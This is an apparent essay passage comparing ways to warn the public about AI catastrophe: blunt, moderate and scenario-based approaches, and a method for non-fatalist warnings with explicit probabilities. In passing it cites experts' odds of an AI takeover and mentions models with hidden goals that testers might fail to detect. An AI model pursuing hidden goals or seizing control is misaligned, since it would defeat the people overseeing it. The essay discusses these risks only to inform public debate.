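A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported asking one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Another group judged how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would break, and gave an answer about three times as high. But a break with an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. Each extra event in AI 2027 makes the whole sequence less likely, although it makes the story easier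 to picture.

The two endings may also make readers think the odds are even, but Kokotajlo has put his own p(doom) at about 70%. The year in the title became a liability too. It was the team's single most likely year for the key breakthroughs, not a date by which they confidently expected them. If 2028 arrives without a superintelligence, critics will find the scenario easy to mock, even if it turns out to be right about everything except the pace.

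### Danger with a plan, or with a good future

Suleyman follows his warnings in *The Coming Wave* with ten steps towards containing dangerous technology. In short, he wants:

1. much more research on technical safety
2. outside audits of AI systems
3. control of choke points, such as the supply of chips, to buy time
4. critics who help to build the technology
5. companies with aims besides profit
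6. governments that understand technology well enough to regulate it
7. international treaties
8. a culture in which people admit failures openly
9. public movements that demand change
10. a way of making all these efforts support one another

Some steps are specific. For the first, he suggests a law requiring companies to spend at least 20% of their advanced research budgets on safety. Other steps, such as improving culture, would be hard to carry out or check. But the list gives very different readers something to do. A minister could write the law, an engineer could audit a model, and the arts reporter could join a movement.

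A list of partial measures can offer more protection than it appears to. If ten measures each had a 20% chance of preventing a catastrophe and succeeded or failed independently, the chance that at least one worked would be about 89%. But the steps are far from independent, because laws, audits and treaties all need governments that are willing to act. Without that willingness, several steps will fail together. Suleyman himself doubts that containment is possible in the world as it is, yet insists that it must be possible. He is honest about the difficulty, but the need for containment is no reason to expect it to succeed.

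Amodei had earlier described a good future instead of a plan. In "Machines of Loving Grace", published in October 2024, he imagined AI achieving 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years, curing most diseases and lifting billions of people out of poverty. He wrote that fear motivates people but is not enough. In his later essay, he said he had wanted to give people "something inspiring to fight for", which he thought both accelerationists and safety advocates had failed to do.

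Another reason to include good futures in an honest warning is that they are part of what people would give up by stopping AI development. About 60 million people die each year. If powerful AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would mean six million more deaths. But if the delay lowered the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, it would save eight million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. A reduction of 0.075 points would be enough to break even. So even a reader who is very optimistic about AI's benefits could favour a delay, provided that someone would use the time well.

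Readers may remember the promised cures but forget the condition attached to them. Describing a beautiful future may encourage people to support careful work on AI, or simply to want that future sooner. In Roniger's study, readers who felt hopeful were less keen on a pause, a drawback that a company may see as a benefit if it doesn't want a pause.

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary released in March 2026, presents both the fear and the hope about AI. Daniel Roher, who directed it with Charlie Tyrell, is about to become a father and wants to know what kind of world his child will live in. He hears from people who expect catastrophe, enthusiasts who promise abundance, and heads of AI companies, including Altman and Amodei. He is a good guide for a general audience because even someone with no interest in computers might ask his question.

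An "apocaloptimist" takes the possibility of an apocalypse seriously but refuses to give up on a good outcome. The word is useful because it reminds people that they don't have to choose between denial and despair. But it doesn't specify how likely an apocalypse is or how to prevent one, so someone who wants a worldwide ban and someone who expects engineers to solve every problem could both call themselves apocaloptimists. Viewers who hear from each camp in turn may also assume that the truth lies halfway between them, though the order of the interviews is no evidence of that.

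### Leading with present harms

Some campaigners hardly mention extinction and instead talk about lost jobs, harm to children, deepfakes or the water and electricity that data centres use. This makes practical sense because people can already see these harms, messages about them test better than messages about extinction, and residents can object to them at the next council meeting.

In written testimony to the US Senate in 2023, Amodei described long-term risks as abstract and distant, and suggested approaching them indirectly by first dealing with nearer dangers that would "serve as practice". This argument makes sense if there is time to practise, but it is harder to reconcile with his view that AI more capable than any Nobel Prize winner could be only a few years away.

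Soares gives four reasons against hiding a fear of extinction behind other issues:

- It is dishonest, and listeners notice. People argue less convincingly about things they consider secondary, and may seem confused or evasive.
- It is probably unnecessary. At dinners where others brought up AI-assisted terrorism, Soares has heard an elected official reply that self-improving AI worried him more.
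- It leads to the wrong remedies. A law against deepfakes does nothing to stop a company from building a superintelligence.
- There may not be time to introduce people to the danger gradually.

The third reason is the strongest. A tenant who is afraid that the wiring will start a fire might complain about the peeling paint instead, because she thinks the landlord will find that easier to accept. He may well repaint the hall, but the wiring will be as dangerous as before, and he will believe he has dealt with her complaint.

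The evidence for the second issue comes from Soares's own conversations. Officials who meet with the president of MIRI are probably more worried about AI than most, and they may say things in private that they wouldn't say to voters. The fourth depends on how soon a superintelligence might arrive, which nobody knows. Soares admits that the issues overlap somewhat, so a remedy for one may sometimes help with another.

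His charge of dishonesty doesn't apply to everyone who leads with present harms. Many people who campaign about jobs care mostly about jobs. Even a campaigner who fears extinction can start with a layoff or a scandal, as long as she doesn't hide that fear. A doctor may begin with the cough that brought the patient in, but she can't leave out the tumour on the scan. Hiding the fear could also hurt the campaigner's cause later, because supporters who joined to protect their jobs may feel tricked when she asks them to back a treaty against superintelligence.

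### The five approaches side by side

| Approach | Aim | Typical wording | Main audience | Result so far | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt warning | A treaty against superintelligence | "Everyone dies", after an "if" | The public and officials | A bestseller, but no treaty | Near-certainty that the evidence may not support |
| Sober middle | Limited rules and careful development | "Autonomy risks" | Policymakers and business readers | Wide coverage and praise for its remedies | Readers may miss how bad the outcome could be |
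| Two endings | A concrete forecast with a turning point | A dated story | People who follow AI or make policy | Read by the vice president | Readers mistake a scenario for a prediction |
| Plan or good future | Enough hope to act | Steps, cures, "apocaloptimist" | General readers and filmgoers | No good measure of its effect | Comfort without a remedy, or eagerness to build |
| Present harms | A broad coalition | Jobs, children, data centres | Voters and local campaigners | Strong scores in message tests | A hidden fear and possibly the wrong laws |

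The results don't show which approach is best, because sales, press coverage and test scores measure different things and nobody has compared the five approaches on the same audience. The communicators also want different policies, so they would judge success differently. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban, which Amodei would hardly count as a success, and he would see Amodei's transparency rules as only a small gain.

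The approaches may also depend on one another. Amodei can present himself as the sensible moderate only because other people take more extreme positions on either side of him. If Yudkowsky and Soares had written a gentler book, Amodei's essay might have seemed like the extreme one. Blunt warnings that few people accept could therefore still help more moderate proposals gain support, or they could make every warning seem cranky, as Amodei fears.

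### When the person giving the warning builds the technology

Amodei writes that the people closest to the technology should "simply tell the truth" about it. They know things that outsiders don't, but his company's income depends on building what he warns about, which gives him reasons to distort the truth. Exaggerating what AI can do might attract investors, while understating the danger, or the chance of stopping it, might help keep governments from closing the company down.

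Amodei's statements therefore deserve different amounts of trust. An AI executive would probably say that nobody can stop AI whether or not it was true, so his saying it is weak evidence. The argument has to be judged on its merits, and its claim about enforcement is rather weak. Amodei is more credible when he says things that could harm his interests. Greenblatt praised him for insisting on limits to what democratic governments may do with AI, which was likely to annoy the government of Anthropic's home country.

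Amodei has also been more candid about his estimate in some places than in others. He has put the risk of a terrible outcome as high as 25%, but he writes that nothing in his essay's account of the dangers is meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood". Uncertainty is a good reason to give a range, and a reader deciding whether to support a costly law would learn more from "between 10% and 25%" than from a reminder that nobody can predict the future. Soares, who thinks the odds are worse, told KERA that nobody would board an aeroplane with a 10% chance of crashing.

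Greenblatt's most serious criticism was that Amodei gave the impression that Anthropic had the problem under control. He thought that even if the company led its rivals by three months, the chance of an AI takeover would still be around 20%. One reader replied that he hadn't got that impression from Amodei, who says plainly that legislation is needed. But Anthropic's head of alignment science later wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, which few people who read only Amodei's essay would have guessed.

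Suleyman has the same conflict of interest. He ran an AI company when he published his ten steps, and in November 2025, as head of AI at Microsoft, he announced a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence". He might say that he is following his own fourth step, that critics should help build the technology, but that advice also serves his interests because he already builds it.

People outside the companies have interests too. MIRI depends on donors who share its fears, and Yudkowsky has staked his reputation on those fears for two decades. Kokotajlo has given better evidence of his sincerity than most. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them. His refusal shows that he meant what he said, but it is no reason to prefer his estimate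 of 70% to Greenblatt's 40%.

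## What a non-fatalist warning contains

Kokotajlo puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 70%. Yet according to the blog of his team, the AI Futures Project, he testified on 30 September 2026 before a US Senate subcommittee whose responsibilities include disaster management. A person who expects a catastrophe can still hope to prevent it, and philosophers have tried to explain what that hope consists of.

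### Hope without optimism

On the standard account, a person hopes for an outcome if she wants it and believes it is possible but not certain. The philosopher J. P. Day required only that she give it "some degree of probability, however small". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* (2017) notes that almost no version of the account sets a minimum probability. An optimist thinks the good outcome is likely. Someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 95% can therefore hope that humanity survives without being an optimist.

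Adrienne Martin objects that the account leaves something out. *How We Hope*, Stonestreet's review of Martin's book of the same name, describes Martin's example of Alan and Bess, two patients with advanced cancer who have run out of standard treatments. Both join a trial of a drug that has a 1% chance of helping them. Bess says she joined because of that chance, while Alan says he joined to help future patients. Bess seems to hope more than Alan, although they want a cure equally badly and have the same odds.

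Martin's remedy adds two steps. First, Bess treats the 1% chance as good enough for her to act on her wish for a cure, for instance by making plans. Second, she treats the wish as a reason to make those plans. Alan can accept the same 1% and decide that it is too small to plan around. Martin thinks a person's estimate of the odds has to fit the evidence, but what she does with that estimate depends on her other aims.

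Some critics reply that people also hope against their own judgement. Alan might say that he can't help hoping, although he thinks he shouldn't. That seems right about the feeling of hope, but Martin's two steps are still useful to anyone giving a warning. A speaker can tell listeners the odds as she sees them and let them decide whether those odds are worth acting on.

Hope doesn't rule out fatalism. Someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance of survival whatever anyone does can still hope to survive, just as a lottery player can hope to win. A warning gives people a reason to act only if it shows them that the outcome depends on what somebody does.

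The writer and activist Rebecca Solnit comes close to describing a non-fatalist warning in *Hope In The Dark* (2017), where she says that "in the spaciousness of uncertainty is room to act". She argues that optimists and pessimists both excuse themselves from acting because they think they know what will happen, which makes her pessimist a fatalist. In *Why climate despair is a luxury* (2023), she contrasts the warning "You could be annihilated" with the prophecy "You will be annihilated", which leaves nothing to do.

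Changing "will" to "could" isn't enough to make a warning non-fatalist. "Could" covers a 1% risk as well as a 90% one, so it can hide how worried the speaker is. People also can't always influence an uncertain outcome. Passengers in a storm don't know whether their plane will land safely, but only the pilot can do much about it.

### Five parts

A warning that leaves room for action should tell people:

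1. whose estimate it is, and how uncertain
2. what the outcome depends on
3. which decisions are still open
4. who can take them
5. what would change the estimate

People who write emergency warnings use a similar list. PreventionWeb's *Key elements of effective warnings* recommends naming the source, the hazard, the location, the time and what to do. One of its examples replaces "Fire approaching. Evacuate now" with a message that names the fire department, the neighbourhood, the highway to take and a road that is blocked. The longer message is no gentler, since it also warns that wildfires can kill, but it gives drivers the information they need to leave.

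The best-supported part of a non-fatalist warning is instructions on what to do. In *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021) tested tornado warnings on 273 American students, adding instructions to the text, the graphic, both or neither. Instructions improved students' understanding and made them more confident that they could protect themselves and that doing so would work. These two beliefs make up efficacy in Witte's model. But the experiment measured only what students thought, so it doesn't show whether they would take shelter.

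These results may not carry over fully to AI. Mileti and Peek (2000) concluded that people respond to warnings in much the same way whether the danger is a flood, an explosion or a toxic chemical. They take shelter or leave when they believe they are in imminent danger and think the action suits the situation. But nobody can run from an AI that threatens everyone. In a later experiment, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues removed one element at a time from warnings about a wildfire and a chemical release (*Content Mapping*). The effects depended on the hazard and on which element was missing, so the elements that matter most for tornadoes may not matter most for AI.

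The case for the other parts rests mainly on judgement. US intelligence analysts follow similar rules, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. They must describe their sources, state their assumptions and name signs that would change their conclusions. They must also keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the estimate, and not avoid a difficult judgement just to reduce the risk of being wrong. These are sensible professional rules, but they don't show that such a warning would persuade more people. The main reason to follow them is that listeners can then check what they hear.

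### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose an AI researcher says, "AI will probably kill us all by 2030." American intelligence analysts use "probably" to mean a 55–80% chance. Say she means a 60% chance that AI will kill every human being by the end of 2030. A non-fatalist version of her warning has to keep the 60%, so changing "probably" to "possibly" would understate the risk.

Someone who gives a 60% estimate should say that it is her own judgement and that most researchers in surveys have given much lower figures. She can think 60% is the best single figure and still have little confidence in it.

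Next, she has to say what the outcome depends on. It would be easy to write "AI will probably kill us all if nobody acts", but that could soften the claim by accident. If she meant 60% after allowing for the chance that governments will act, the risk if they don't must be higher. For example, she might believe this:

| What governments do | Chance | Risk of extinction | Share of the total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
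| Agree on binding limits | 20% | 20% | 4 points |
| Fail to agree | 80% | 70% | 56 points |
| **Overall** | | | **60%** |

An honest rewrite therefore contains a grimmer figure than the original, 70%. It also shows that she thinks limits would lower the risk by 50 percentage points, to 20%, which her first sentence left out. She can include the 20% only if she believes it, not just to cheer people up.

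Some decisions are still open. For example, the American and Chinese governments can decide whether to agree on limits on AI, and the heads of a few companies can decide whether to slow down before anyone forces them to.

Finally, she should say what would change her mind. Perhaps she would lower her estimate to 40% if outside testers could reliably find hidden goals in the most capable models. If she gives them a 20% chance of succeeding, a failure has to raise her estimate to 65%, because

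0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 65% = 60%.

If she would lower her estimate after a success but wouldn't raise it after a failure, her 60% is already too high by her own reasoning.

Her new warning might read:

> I'm an AI researcher, and I think there is about a 60% chance that AI will kill every human being by the end of 2030. This is my own judgement. I'm not very confident in the exact figure, and most surveyed researchers have given much lower ones. I'd put the risk at 70% if governments fail to limit the most powerful systems, and at 20% if they agree on binding limits. The American and Chinese governments can still negotiate those limits, and the heads of the leading companies can slow down without waiting for them. I'd lower my estimate to 40% if outside testers could reliably find hidden goals in the most capable models, and raise it to 65% if they tried and failed.

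This version is much longer than the original and would make a poor slogan. A campaigner could still put "AI will probably kill us all unless governments stop it" on a placard, as long as she believes it and gives the full version to anyone who asks.

Christiano's warnings in November 2026 included several of these parts. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50% if Labs Fail* (2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover at 10% within one year and near 50% within three if the companies fail to take proactive steps. In Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, the introduction to a podcast interview, he gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. Repeating the one-in-three figure as the chance of a takeover would more than triple his one-year takeover estimate.

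A report can also make it unclear whose estimate it is citing. Patel notes that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, but the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, identifies him by his new seat on the board. The headline is accurate, but a hurried reader might think the estimate is OpenAI's.

Kokotajlo's team offers an example of changing an estimate in public. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence. The new dates may be wrong, but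 readers can check whether the team had a reason for moving them.

### A senator, a researcher and an arts reporter

The researcher should give every audience the same estimate. If she told a senator 60% and a worried citizen 5%, she would be deceiving at least one of them. The decisions she spends the most time on should depend on the audience.

A senator needs to know about decisions that senators can make, such as how to vote on the FRONTIER Act, and how much difference they would make. Suppose the researcher thinks this domestic oversight law would lower the overall risk from 60% to 57%, much less than the international agreement that would bring it down to 20%. Even that modest reduction would save 240 million lives in expectation, counting only people now alive. She should also give her estimate separately from her advice, so that the senator can accept the estimate and reject the advice.

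The senator will hear from people with lower estimates, so it helps to say which recommendations don't depend on whose estimate is right. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo put the chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at over 50%. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote a critique calling the case for doom unfalsifiable, put it at around 20%. They agreed that society needs a plan that makes sense either way, and the senator can ask for one without choosing between their estimates.

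An AI researcher can test the assumptions behind the estimate and may be able to change what a company does. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would immediately give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). A warning to people like him should say what might improve that chance, as Christiano's does. He wants the companies to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This is more useful than telling them to slow down, because a security engineer can see how her own work would help end the pause.

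The citizen might be Forlini's friend, the arts reporter, whose question about what to do went unanswered in Coxon's posts. She has little influence, and the researcher should admit it. She could ask her senators how they plan to vote on a particular bill, which would take ten minutes, or join a group that will still be asking next year. Neither is likely to decide the outcome. The warning should also rule out harmful actions, such as threatening people who work at AI companies, just as the wildfire message ruled out the blocked road.

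How much to ask of the person being warned is a matter of judgement. Someone who can do only a little shouldn't have to read every new forecast to prove that she takes the danger seriously.

### When nobody knows what would work

Sometimes a speaker believes a catastrophe is likely and knows of no good way to prevent it. Some experts are close to this position. Patel reports that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. But an approach with a 40% chance of working would still be far better than Bess's drug.

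If the speaker has nothing to recommend, she should say so, but she shouldn't claim that no remedy exists just because she doesn't know of one. She can list the ideas she has rejected and why, so that listeners can look for mistakes. She can also ask for more time or more people to search for a solution, if she thinks either would help.

It is manipulative to reassure an audience with invented odds, for instance by telling them that a petition will probably save them when the speaker has no reason to think so. Suppose Bess's doctor is afraid that she will despair and falsely tells her that the drug works for 30% of patients, so she spends her last months in hospital instead of at home. She thinks she chose this, but the doctor steered her choice. This would be manipulation even if the drug happened to cure her. A speaker who invents odds for a petition likewise manipulates people who might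 have spent their time on something else. Exaggerating the danger to make them sign is wrong for the same reason.

One defence of false hope is that it can come true, because people who expect to succeed try harder. That might happen if the petition could work, but if it can't, they will only waste more effort. Solnit herself warns that misplaced hope ends in disappointment. The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks hope in its stronger form means acting as if the odds were better than one believes. Martin disagrees, arguing that hopeful people usually see the real odds and consider them good enough to try. Even if Pettit is right, a researcher who starts each morning as if her project will succeed has chosen that attitude knowing the odds, and nobody can make that choice for her by lying.

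A speaker can still comfort people with things that are true. She can tell a frightened student that many experts give much lower estimates, and that he isn't responsible for solving the problem alone.

Hope may also be worth having when it can't change the outcome. The philosopher Luc Bovens argues that imagining a good future is pleasant, helps people understand what they want, and is part of loving someone. Jonathan Lear describes a more extreme kind he calls radical hope. Plenty Coups, a chief of the Crow, kept faith that his people would find a new way to live when they could no longer hunt and fight as before, although he couldn't picture it. People might still hope in this way after permanently losing control to machines, but not after going extinct. Radical hope is also a poor guide to policy, because people who can't say what they are hoping for can't tell which decisions would bring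 it closer.
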